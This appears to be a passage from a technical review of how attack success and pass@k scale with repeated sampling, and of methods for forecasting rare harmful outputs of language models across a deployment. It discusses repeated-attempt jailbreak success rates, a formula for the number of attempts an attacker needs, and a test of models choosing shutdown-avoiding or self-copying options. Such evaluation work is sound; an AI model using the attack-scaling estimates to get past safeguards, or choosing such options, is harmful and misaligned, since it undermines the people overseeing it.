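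Both exponents come from the same attempts, so their agreement supports the explanation of the measured curve but is not evidence about what happens beyond it. With 10,000 attempts per prompt, prompts with p = 0.00001 and p = 0.000001 usually look the same. Kazdan and colleagues report a similar limit in their experiments, where they could not estimate probabilities below 0.0001. The next section covers methods that use the fitted distribution to fill in this unmeasured range.

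The average failure rate over a finite set of prompts cannot keep following a power law as k grows. Among 128 problems that the model can solve at all, one has the smallest success probability p. Once k is far above 1/p for that problem, it accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the average failure rate falls exponentially. A power law measured on a benchmark therefore holds only over a range of k, and the hardest prompts determine where that range ends.

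### The exception of Llama 3 8B

For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, that range ended early, if it existed at all. Hughes and colleagues had observed that its −log(ASR@k) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the model gave a harmful answer to each of the 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts. The set contained no group of requests with extremely small p to slow the average's decline.

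If p is never below some minimum m, the average failure rate after k attempts is at most (1 − m)^k. With m = 0.001, this limit is 37% after 1,000 attempts, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000.

A small change at the bottom of the distribution of p can switch the average failure rate from a power-law decline to a roughly exponential one. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the average failure rate falls as a power law with b = 1, and about 1% of prompts remain unsolved after a thousand attempts. If p is spread evenly between 1% and 10% instead, the expected share unsolved is about one in two million, even though the average single-attempt probability rises only from 5% to 5.5%.

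The shape of the average curve and the lack of very small estimated probabilities are stronger evidence against a power law than the fact that every request eventually produced a harmful answer. That fact alone would not rule out a power law. If the success probabilities of the 159 requests had come from the Beta(1, 99) distribution, which produces a power law, there would be about a 20% chance that all of the requests succeeded within 10,000 attempts.

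Llama 3 8B's lack of a power law is a bad sign for safety. It means the set contained no requests that the model refused almost every time, so its ASR@k rose towards 100% faster than the other models' did.

### Levi's memorisation model

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived a similar curve from a different starting point. Levi considers a model that has memorised the answer to every prompt but recalls answers imperfectly, perhaps because recall takes a sequence of steps. Each prompt has its own fixed chance of a failed recall, and these chances follow a Beta distribution. Assuming independent attempts and a perfect grader, Levi finds that the average failure rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k, when k is large.

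Levi uses p for the probability of failure, so Levi's β corresponds to b. Fitting the model to several of Brown and colleagues' curves gave an α between 2 and 20 and a β of about 0.35, which is within the range of slopes that Schaeffer and colleagues report for Pythia. Together these values imply an average single-attempt success rate between about 2% and 15%. Levi concludes that most of the problems were hard for the models, while the easy ones needed fewer than a hundred attempts.

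Levi also multiplies the curve by a factor 𝒜, the highest pass@k the model can reach. This has the same effect as assuming that a fraction 1 − 𝒜 of the prompts have p = 0.

This derivation hardly depends on memory. Any process that gives each prompt a fixed chance of success, with the chances following a Beta distribution, leads to the same formula. Levi acknowledges that many other models would produce the same behaviour and counts this as a strength, since it suggests that the result does not depend on the details. A good fit to the data is therefore no evidence that language models solve problems by recalling memorised answers.

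Levi assumes a particular distribution and gets a formula that holds for every k and can include a ceiling. Schaeffer and colleagues assume only how the density behaves near zero, so their theorems cover many distributions besides the Beta but hold only for large k. Their result also works in both directions, so it can explain why a power law is missing as well as why one appears.

### Could the attempts be correlated instead?

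Levi also offers an alternative explanation, in which every prompt can be equally hard but successive attempts become increasingly redundant. The i-th attempt counts as only i^(−κ) of an independent attempt, for some positive κ. With κ = 1, 10,000 attempts count as about ten independent ones, and average failure again falls as a power law. With suitable values of κ, this version also comes close to Brown and colleagues' curves at large k.

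Levi tested the idea on a small image model trained to reproduce 400 pictures of clothing. An attempt succeeded if the reproduction was close enough to the original. The predicted curves roughly matched the measured ones, and the errors on different attempts were correlated across the pictures. But this correlation would appear even if the attempts were independent, as long as some pictures were harder to reproduce than others. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the correlation came from redundant attempts or from varying difficulty.

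In ordinary repeated sampling, each attempt is a fresh draw, so redundancy between attempts cannot explain the power law. Correlation could explain it when an agent remembers its earlier failures, or when several attempts share the same random choices. Levi, too, presents the correlation model as an effective description of the curves.

### Why difficulty might be spread this way

None of this explains why the difficulty distribution has the right shape near zero. *DecompRL* (2026) suggests that a problem may have several separate kinds of difficulty, and that the greatest of them determines how many attempts it takes. The argument treats a problem as solved once k reaches 1/p. Brown and colleagues' formula, pass@k = e^(−a·k^(−b)), then gives the share of problems with 1/p below k, and the logarithm of 1/p follows a Gumbel distribution. This distribution typically describes the largest of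 many random quantities, such as the highest flood of each year.

This interpretation covers both small and large k, but it was inferred from the fitted formula. Someone would have to measure the separate difficulties of real problems to find out whether the largest one determines the outcome.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the average follows a power law partly because people who build benchmarks deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, avoiding sets that are too easy or too hard. They also suggest that researchers are more likely to take an interest in data sets with striking patterns such as power laws, so the published examples may overstate how common such patterns are.

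If benchmark design is an important part of the answer, the exponent depends on both the model and the prompt set, so a forecaster cannot carry it over from one set to another. Removing the hardest prompts could turn a power law into an exponential curve, and adding many very hard ones could lower b. Real users' requests to a deployed model are not selected the way benchmark prompts are. A power law on HarmBench is therefore weak evidence that harm rates over those requests would follow one, and even weaker evidence about what the exponent would be.

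## Predicting thousands of attempts from a small sampling budget

Suppose an evaluator makes a hundred attempts at each prompt and wants to know pass@1,000. Some forecasting methods extend the measured pass@k curve to larger k. Others estimate how difficulty is distributed across prompts and calculate pass@k from that distribution.

We can test forecasting methods on the invented Beta(0.3, 29.7) set from the previous section because we know its true pass@k, which is 8.4% at 10 attempts, 36% at 100, 66% at 1,000 and 83% at 10,000. If the set has enough prompts for random variation to average out, any error in a forecast comes from the method.

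### The plug-in estimate

The simplest method is the plug-in estimate, which puts each prompt's observed success rate into the formula for pass@k. It can greatly underestimate pass@k once k exceeds b, the number of attempts sampled per prompt.

The plug-in estimate gives a prompt with no successes a zero chance of success at every k. A prompt with one success in a hundred attempts gets p = 0.01, which makes success within a thousand attempts almost certain. The plug-in estimate of pass@1,000 is therefore almost exactly the share of prompts that have already succeeded at least once. For the invented set, the estimate is 36% at a thousand attempts and would still be 36% at a million.

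### A straight line on logarithmic axes

Brown and colleagues' power law for −log(pass@k) suggests another method. The evaluator computes the unbiased estimate of pass@k for every k up to b, averages it over the prompts, and plots −log(pass@k) against k on log-log axes. The evaluator then fits a straight line to the points by least squares and extends it to the k of interest.

In the invented set, a line through the values for 10 and 100 attempts predicts 65% at 1,000 attempts and 84% at 10,000, both close to the true values. For the Beta(1, 99) set, whose curve bends more, the same method predicts 82% at 1,000 attempts, but the true value is 91%.

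Kazdan and colleagues describe further problems with the line when it is used on real data. The points on the curve are not independent, because for a single prompt they are all calculated from the same count of successes. For example, two successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.778 for pass@5, and the second estimate adds no information to the first. A hundred points that lie neatly on a line are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear.

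The points also differ in precision. For one prompt with p = 0.01 and a hundred attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 percentage points for pass@100. Ordinary least squares weights all the points equally despite these differences.

More seriously, the early part of a curve can hide the part that matters. Suppose the share of unsolved prompts after k attempts is

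0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2

The first term starts much larger but shrinks quickly, and by 1,000 attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from the second. Extending a straight line through the failure rates measured at 1 and 10 attempts would give a prediction that 0.4% of prompts remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6%.

Judging by their printed formula, Kazdan and colleagues test a slightly different line from that of Brown and colleagues. They fit −log(pass@k) itself as a linear function of log(k), without taking the second logarithm, which makes pass@k a power law that grows without limit. In the invented set, pass@k rises 4.3-fold between 10 and 100 attempts, so this line predicts another 4.3-fold rise, to 153%, at 1,000.

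### Fitting the difficulty distribution in bins

Schaeffer and colleagues fit the difficulty distribution instead of the curve. They compute each prompt's observed success rate, divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins on a logarithmic scale, and count the prompts in each bin. The lowest bin runs from zero to 1/b and holds the prompts with no successes, whose probabilities are too small to measure. They then choose the Beta or Kumaraswamy distribution that makes these counts most likely. They estimate that the largest probability in the set is slightly above the highest observed rate.

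They designed the method to estimate the exponent of the power law. On synthetic data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of the error from a straight-line fit. They calculate that the straight-line fit would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to be as accurate. Kazdan and colleagues use the method to predict pass@k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

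The weakness is that a prompt's observed rate can differ a lot from its true p. In the Beta(1, 99) set, 63% of prompts have p below 0.01. After a hundred attempts at each prompt, only 50% have no successes, so the lowest bin holds too few prompts and the set looks easier than it is.

Kazdan and colleagues found the opposite error. They simulated 10,000 prompts with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, made a hundred attempts at each, and found that the fitted distribution put too much weight near zero. On real data, the method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. They attribute the error to the bins, which they describe as wider for small values. This explanation is doubtful, because bins on a logarithmic scale normally get narrower towards zero.

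### Fitting the success counts directly

Kazdan and colleagues do without bins and fit the counts of successes. If a prompt's p comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, the probability of s successes in b attempts is

C(b, s) · Be(s + α, b − s + β) / Be(α, β)

where Be is the beta function, Be(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial model. A computer multiplies these probabilities over all the prompts and searches for the α and β that make the product largest. The forecast is then

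pass@k = 1 − Be(α, β + k) / Be(α, β)

For a prompt that has only failed, the method computes how likely that result is under each candidate distribution, so it never has to assign the prompt a value of p. The chance of a hundred failures in a row is 64% under Beta(0.3, 29.7), 50% under Beta(1, 99), and 37% if p is 1% for every prompt. All three distributions have the same average p, but a large test in which 64% of prompts failed all hundred attempts would clearly favour the first.

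The calculation also works when some prompts have had more attempts than others, because it uses each prompt's own b. Kazdan and colleagues worked out a version that adds a parameter for the largest probability, as in the method with bins, but found that it did not improve the predictions.

The main weakness is the assumed Beta distribution. Its two parameters have to describe the easy prompts and the hard ones together, so results on easy prompts influence the forecast for hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited attempts at a fixed set of prompts, the forecast converges to the value for the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true pass@k.

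The fit needs few attempts per prompt if the assumption holds. Feng and colleagues, who use the same likelihood for harmful answers, simulated 159 prompts with α = 0.4 and β = 4. Ten attempts per prompt gave much better estimates of α and β than five, and fifty were nearly as good as a thousand.

### The anchored formula

In their method, called SABER, Feng and colleagues use the fitted α but replace β with a direct measurement. For large k, the failure rate under a Beta distribution is approximately c · k^(−α), where c is a constant that depends on α and β. Dividing the failure rate at k by the failure rate at b cancels c and gives

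ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@b) · (b/k)^α

(They write n for b and N for k.) The evaluator already knows ASR@b because it is the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer during the test.

Suppose 100 attempts per request give an ASR of 60%, and the fit gives α = 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the share of requests without a harmful answer by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398. That share falls from 40% to 16%, so the forecast ASR is 84%. At 10,000 attempts the factor is 0.158, which leaves 6% of requests without a harmful answer and gives a forecast of 94%.

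The forecast starts from a measured value, so a poor fit among the easy requests causes less error than in the full beta-binomial forecast. But the formula assumes that the power law already holds after b attempts. It does not yet hold in the Beta(1, 99) set, so the formula predicts 95% at 1,000 attempts instead of 91%. Feng and colleagues correct for small numbers of attempts by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to both b and k. This correction gives the right forecast of 91%, but it requires an estimate of β, as the full beta-binomial forecast does.

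The table compares the methods on both invented sets, with 100 attempts per prompt and a target of 1,000.

| Method | Beta(0.3, 29.7) | Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| True pass@1,000 | 66% | 91% |
| Plug-in estimate | 36% | 50% |
| Line in the form of Brown and colleagues | 65% | 82% |
| Line as Kazdan and colleagues print it | 153% | 275% |
| Beta-binomial fit | 66% | 91% |
| Anchored formula, uncorrected | 68% | 95% |

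The beta-binomial fit is exact here because both sets follow a Beta distribution and have enough prompts, whereas a real test meets neither condition.

Feng and colleagues also turn their formula round to find how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a target rate τ:

k ≈ b · ((1 − ASR@b) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

They say that when α is small, risk grows rapidly with the number of attempts, and reaching a target ASR can take surprisingly few. Their formula implies the opposite. If the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 18,000 attempts when α is 0.4, but only about 1,300 when α is 0.8.

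They checked this reversed formula in three cases, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts it would take for the ASR to reach 95%. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. All three true numbers are close to the 200 attempts already made, so these results provide little evidence about how well the formula predicts numbers in the tens of thousands.

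### Combining the fit with each prompt's own record

A fitted Beta distribution describes the whole set of prompts, but the evaluator also has a record for each prompt. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues combine the two in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their approach is hierarchical because it has one distribution for the set and a separate probability for each prompt. It is a form of empirical Bayes because it also estimates the distribution for the set from the data.

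If success rates across prompts follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a prompt with s successes in b attempts has the updated distribution Beta(α + s, β + b − s). Its forecast for k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution, where p is the prompt's success rate. The forecast for the set is the average of its prompts' forecasts.

In the Beta(0.3, 29.7) set, a prompt that failed all 100 attempts has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 new attempts. A prompt with one success in 100 has a 94% chance. The plug-in estimate gives 0% and almost 100% for these prompts. The Bayesian method avoids both extremes because it uses the other prompts to estimate how much of one prompt's record is due to chance.

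If the Beta distribution fits well, the average over a large set of prompts is close to the ordinary beta-binomial forecast. If it fits poorly, the records of individual prompts move the average towards the observed results, though they provide little correction for prompts that have only failed.

Verine and colleagues tested such estimators on three sets of programming problems, including HumanEval and CodeContests. Including a separate share of prompts with p exactly zero was particularly informative in one setting, where many of the probabilities were close to zero. They also use the model to judge when more attempts are likely to help, but caution that this judgement depends on how well the fitted distribution approximates the real one.

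### Choosing which prompts to sample

All of these methods can use an equal number of attempts at every prompt. Kazdan and colleagues argue that this wastes attempts on easy prompts. A prompt will succeed within 1,000 attempts whether p = 0.25 or p = 0.75, so the difference doesn't affect pass@1,000. They therefore give each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, which means that a prompt that has succeeded once isn't tried again until all the others have succeeded. Ties go to the prompt with the fewest attempts, and any remaining ties are broken at random.

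Choosing prompts in this way does not bias the beta-binomial fit towards failures. Each choice depends only on results already in the data, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not contain α or β, and the same α and β still maximize it. Straight-line fits cannot use this method because they need the same number of attempts at every prompt.

To support the rule, Kazdan and colleagues prove a result, their Lemma 1, about the best way to divide a budget when the evaluator uses the plug-in estimate. With b_i attempts at prompt i, the observed success rate has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/b_i. A small error in that rate changes the estimated chance of k failures by k(1 − p_i)^(k−1) times as much. The prompt therefore contributes a variance of about

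k² · p_i · (1 − p_i)^(2k−1) / b_i

For a fixed total budget, the sum of these variances is smallest when b_i is proportional to

√(p_i · (1 − p_i)^(2k−1))

This expression is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 for k = 1,000, so harder prompts should get more attempts only until p falls to that value. A prompt with p = 0.0005 should get about 29 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.005, which will almost certainly succeed within a thousand attempts, and about four times as many as one with p = 0.00001, which will almost certainly fail in all thousand.

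The lemma is a rough guide in practice. It assumes that the evaluator already knows every p, and it concerns the plug-in estimate, whereas the method uses a beta-binomial fit. It also relies on an approximation that needs many successes per prompt, but a prompt with p = 0.0005 produces none in a hundred attempts 95% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that a similar result holds for their method. On their set of harmful requests, though, the adaptive rule's allocation of attempts was closer to the lemma's optimum than equal allocation was.

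They could not isolate the benefit of adaptive allocation on real data. In simulations, it helped most when p was evenly spread, or when a set had many easy prompts and a few very hard ones. It gave little or no advantage when most prompts were hard, because the adaptive rule then also spreads attempts almost equally. Sets of harmful requests are often like this, since a safety-trained model refuses most of them nearly every time.

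Prompts that can never succeed are a problem for the rule, but in one simulation the attempts they used improved the forecast. Half the prompts had p = 0.3 and the other half had p = 0. The easy prompts needed about three attempts each to succeed once, and the impossible ones took all the remaining attempts. Those attempts showed that the failing prompts were probably impossible, so the forecast approached the true value of 50% much faster than with equal allocation.

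The same behaviour can also waste the budget on a prompt that never succeeds. One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer key, and the larger Llama model never solved it. Under the adaptive rule, that problem would have received every remaining attempt once the other 127 had each succeeded once. The proof that the forecast converges also assumes that no prompt has p = 0. An evaluator could limit the waste by capping the attempts at any one prompt, and the beta-binomial fit would remain valid.

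Adding prompts is often a better use of the budget than adding attempts. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts. On their real data the differences were small. With about 800 attempts in total, the average error was 3.0 percentage points for 80 requests with ten attempts each, 3.4 for 159 requests with five, and 3.5 for 40 requests with twenty. With about 8,000 attempts, all three divisions had errors between 2.1 and 2.3 points. (Their table labels both budgets as ten times larger, but multiplying the requests by the attempts gives these totals.)

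### Tests against known results

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), with three to six models for each. They used existing records of 10,000 attempts per prompt, gave each forecasting method a small part of them, and compared its predictions for up to 1,000 attempts with the values from the full records. The beta-binomial fit with adaptive allocation came closest across the models and data sets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

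It is unclear how little data the method needed. One passage gives a range of 1 to 100 attempts per prompt. Another gives 10 to 1,000 attempts for the whole set, or at most about eight per prompt in a set of 128. The caption to the main comparison gives 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per prompt. If the caption is right, a forecast for 1,000 attempts per prompt extrapolates to about 13 times the number sampled.

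The comparison with the straight line is unfair to Brown and colleagues if Kazdan and colleagues used the formula as printed in their experiments. They probably did, because they report predictions above 100%, which Brown and colleagues' original formula cannot produce. They capped these predictions at 100% before calculating the errors, but the error is still large wherever the true rate is low. On the Beta(0.3, 29.7) set, the printed formula would have an error of 34 points, compared with less than one point for the original.

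The beta-binomial fit might well have been more accurate than the original form too. Feng and colleagues found their anchored formula more accurate than a straight line fitted to −log(ASR@k). In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, fitting a distribution also worked better than fitting a line. But the very large gap Kazdan and colleagues show for the regression should not count as evidence against Brown and colleagues' curve.

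The real-data comparison with the method of Schaeffer and colleagues does not separate the benefit of the beta-binomial fit from that of adaptive allocation, because their method received equal numbers of attempts at every prompt while the beta-binomial fit also had the adaptive rule. Kazdan and colleagues separated the two in a simulation. They made 256 attempts at 64 problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and forecast pass@1,000. With equal allocation, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 17 points for the method with bins and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. Adaptive allocation reduced these errors to 5 and 0.2 points.

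Most of the gain in this simulation therefore came from the better fit. However, an even spread is a Beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the fit's assumption was exactly right. The true pass@1,000 was 99.9%, so any method that predicts a value close to 100% would also have done well.

The harm data come from Hughes and colleagues, who stopped attacking a request soon after an attack succeeded, but Kazdan and colleagues describe 10,000 attempts at every prompt. If the records did stop early, the rates treated as true for the easier requests are unreliable.

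Feng and colleagues collected new data for their test, with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. They covered twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models and two graders. From a random hundred attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1,000, and they repeated this five times. The anchored formula had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the twelve errors in their table average to 1.66.)

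The plug-in estimate is a very weak baseline because it predicts almost no growth after the first hundred attempts. Its error of 12.04 points is roughly how much the ASR rose between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The anchored formula predicted most of that rise, but this comparison does not show that it beats every reasonable alternative by as much.

In half of the twelve combinations, the true ASR@1,000 was above 97%, so any forecast near 100% would have been close. In the other six, the mean error was 2.5 points for the anchored formula and 17.3 for the plug-in estimate. The anchored formula's largest error was 6 points, for text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

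Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, one was exact and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate and do not yet know its cause. In a safety test, underestimating is worse than overestimating because the developer would think the model safer than it is.

They also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted the counts of harmful answers. Nine combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The forecasts for the two that failed were still fairly accurate, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points, and the marginal case had the largest error. Passing the test gives only limited reassurance, because requests whose probabilities are tiny but very different produce the same counts.

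The method stayed fairly accurate with fewer requests. The average error was 1.7 points with all 159, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Errors were higher when the number of attempts varied randomly across requests than when the same total was divided equally. With random variation, a version that used the fitted β instead of the measured ASR was slightly more accurate than the anchored formula for a modest target of 200 attempts.

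The more recent *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) tests predictions of different measures, pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. It fits a mixture of one to four Beta distributions, which allows for separate groups of easy and hard tasks. The data included 80 recorded attempts per task for 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, and each prediction used five attempts per task. On sets of 30 competition problems, the mean error was 4.8 points, compared with 12.9 for the plug-in estimate. On a set of 3,600 science questions, it was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7.

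The larger set probably helped, though the models and the difficulty of the questions also differed. A single Beta distribution was enough in every fit to the science questions with five attempts, so the mixture was not the reason. The advantage also disappeared from about 40 attempts per task, when the plug-in estimate of the average of pass@1 to pass@60 became more accurate. Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased estimator when the number of attempts is at least k, and a fitted distribution only when k is larger than the number of attempts.

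### Confidence intervals for the forecasts

A forecast for a thousand attempts needs a margin of error, which the usual methods do not easily supply. Error bars on an average are usually based on the central limit theorem (CLT). For pass@k over a whole data set, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a hierarchical Bayesian model and states that it is unclear how best to build a conventional interval.

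To get an interval for a forecast from their anchored formula, Feng and colleagues compute a standard error for α from the curvature of the likelihood around its maximum. The evaluator then puts each end of the 95% interval for α into the formula. Suppose α is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, so its interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. If the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%, with an interval of 80% to 87%.

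This interval treats the 60% as exact. If the evaluator wants to generalise from the 159 requests to a wider population, the 60% has a standard error of about four points. Multiplied by 0.398, this adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to the forecast.

The intervals of Tironi and colleagues include the uncertainty in all the fitted parameters. They use the delta method, which works out how much the forecast would change with a small change in each parameter. If M is the forecast, g lists these rates of change and Σ is the estimated covariance matrix of the parameters, the 95% interval is

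M ± 1.96 · √(gᵀ Σ g)

They tested this on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, using five attempts per problem to forecast results at 60 attempts. Across 20 models and three measures, including pass@60, every interval contained the value calculated from the full 80 attempts. The intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, so a forecast of 60% would have a range of roughly 46% to 74%.

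The test was too lenient for 60 successes out of 60 to show that the intervals do better than their stated 95%. The intervals allow for another 30 problems being harder or easier, but the target value came from the same 30 problems as the forecast. A stricter test would compare the forecast with results on new problems from the same source.

All of these intervals also assume that the fitted shape is right. Feng and colleagues give an alternative formula for sets in which some requests can never succeed, which limits how high the ASR can go. Suppose 20% of the requests in the example can never succeed. If the ASR for the whole set is 60% after a hundred attempts, it is 75% among the other requests. If α for those is again 0.4, the forecast for the whole set at 1,000 attempts is 72%, well below the interval of 80% to 87%. At 10,000 attempts, the forecast is 77% instead of 94%.

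## Forecasting rare harmful outputs across a whole deployment

The forecasts in the previous section cover a growing number of attempts at a fixed set of prompts. A developer about to release a model also needs to know what will happen when users send it millions of different prompts, most of them only once. The main evidence is often a safety test in which the model gave no harmful answers.

### What a clean test shows

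Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from the traffic the model will receive, samples one answer to each, and finds nothing harmful. If p is the average single-attempt probability of harm, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

If a test of 1,000 trials produces no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3 in 1,000, because at any higher rate the test would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time. At that upper bound, a million requests would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. For t trials with no harmful answers, the bound is about 3/t, because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

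An evaluator needs about three million trials without a harmful answer to show, with 95% confidence, that the model gives fewer than one harmful answer per million requests on average. Showing with the same confidence that a million requests have less than a 5% chance of producing any harmful answer takes about 58 million such trials.

A test that finds no harmful answers provides even less information about the worst prompts. If 0.6% of prompts produced a harmful answer half the time and the rest never did, the average rate of harmful answers would also be 0.3%. The test therefore cannot rule out 6,000 such prompts in a million.

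### From the test prompts to the worst prompt in a deployment

A prompt with p = 0.01 and a prompt with p = 10^−12 will both usually pass a test with one attempt each. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from the same prompts by estimating p for each one. Their method, from February 2025, uses m test prompts to forecast the largest p among n deployment prompts, where n is much larger than m. It assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, and it has five steps:

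1. Estimate p for every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all prompts that score at least as high as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

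The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 at p = 10^−6, −2.22 at p = 10^−4 and 0.37 at p = 0.5. The forecast for p stays between 0 and 1 however far an evaluator extends the line.

Let Q(n) be the value of p that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. A straight line in the scores is then the same as a power law,

−log Q(n) = A · n^(−c)

with A and c positive. Brown and colleagues' formula for pass@k has the same form, but there k counts attempts, while n counts different prompts.

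Suppose the top 1% of prompts reach p = 10^−6 and the top 0.1% reach 10^−4. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the rule, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. That gives 6.1 (p = 0.2%) for one prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 (p = 1.7%) for one in 100,000. No prompt in a test of 1,000 would have come close to either value of p.

### Three measures of deployment risk

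Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk, the largest p among the n prompts, is the simplest because its forecast is just Q(n).

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds some threshold τ. The forecast frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals τ. In the example, about one prompt in 51,000 has a p of at least 1%, so a million prompts would include about 20 that produce a harmful answer at least 1% of the time. Only about one prompt in 2.4 billion would do so at least half the time.

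Jones and colleagues use simulation to estimate aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once. They draw n values of p at random, ordinary ones from the test results and rare high ones from the line, and calculate the risk from these values.

If the example's line holds for all prompts, the average p is about 1.3 in a million, and the forecasts are:

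| Prompts in the deployment | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

With a million prompts, at least one harmful answer is likely even though the worst prompt would usually get a refusal. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. In the example, about 92% of the average p comes from the top 0.1% of prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts contains about one of those. The forecast of aggregate risk therefore depends almost entirely on the part of the line that extends beyond the test data.

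Worst-query risk also varies by chance from one deployment to another. On average, one prompt in n reaches Q(n), so there is a 37% chance that none of a deployment's n prompts reaches it. Even if an evaluator knew Q(n) exactly, the worst prompt would exceed it in the other 63% of deployments. In the example, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a p between 0.7% and 9% in nine out of ten deployments.

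### Why the highest scores might follow a line

The argument for the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, limits the distribution of the largest of many independent draws to three forms, provided that this distribution converges after rescaling. One is the Gumbel distribution, which arises from many distributions whose upper tails shrink roughly exponentially. The other two arise from much heavier tails and from certain tails that end at a fixed maximum.

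Suppose the highest of m scores follows a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β. The chance that all m scores lie below x is then

exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

If a share S(x) of prompts score above x, the same chance is (1 − S(x))^m, which is close to e^(−m·S(x)) when S(x) is small. Setting the two expressions equal gives m·S(x) = e^(−(x − μ)/β), and taking logarithms gives

log S(x) = −x/β + μ/β − log m

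This is a straight line in x with slope −1/β.

The theorem does not determine which of the three forms applies to language models. Jones and colleagues suggest the Gumbel form by analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation used rises. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst one is a crude form of optimization, so −log p for the worst prompt might fall in the same way. This analogy is a reason to try the line, which has to be tested against data before anyone relies on it.

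Even where the Gumbel form is correct, the line may be straight only over a short range. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that normally distributed scores also have Gumbel maxima, although log S is curved for them. One normal score in a hundred lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in a thousand lies more than 3.09 above. A line through these points predicts 4.62 for one in 100,000, which is higher than the true value of 4.26, and the error grows as the line is extended.

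### Tests on Claude models

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents and had a language model generate 100,000 queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would answer a query with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among as many as 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum.

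The baseline method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, which makes −log p log-normal. Ordinary prompts therefore largely determine its forecast for the worst ones.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. Here p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

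The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

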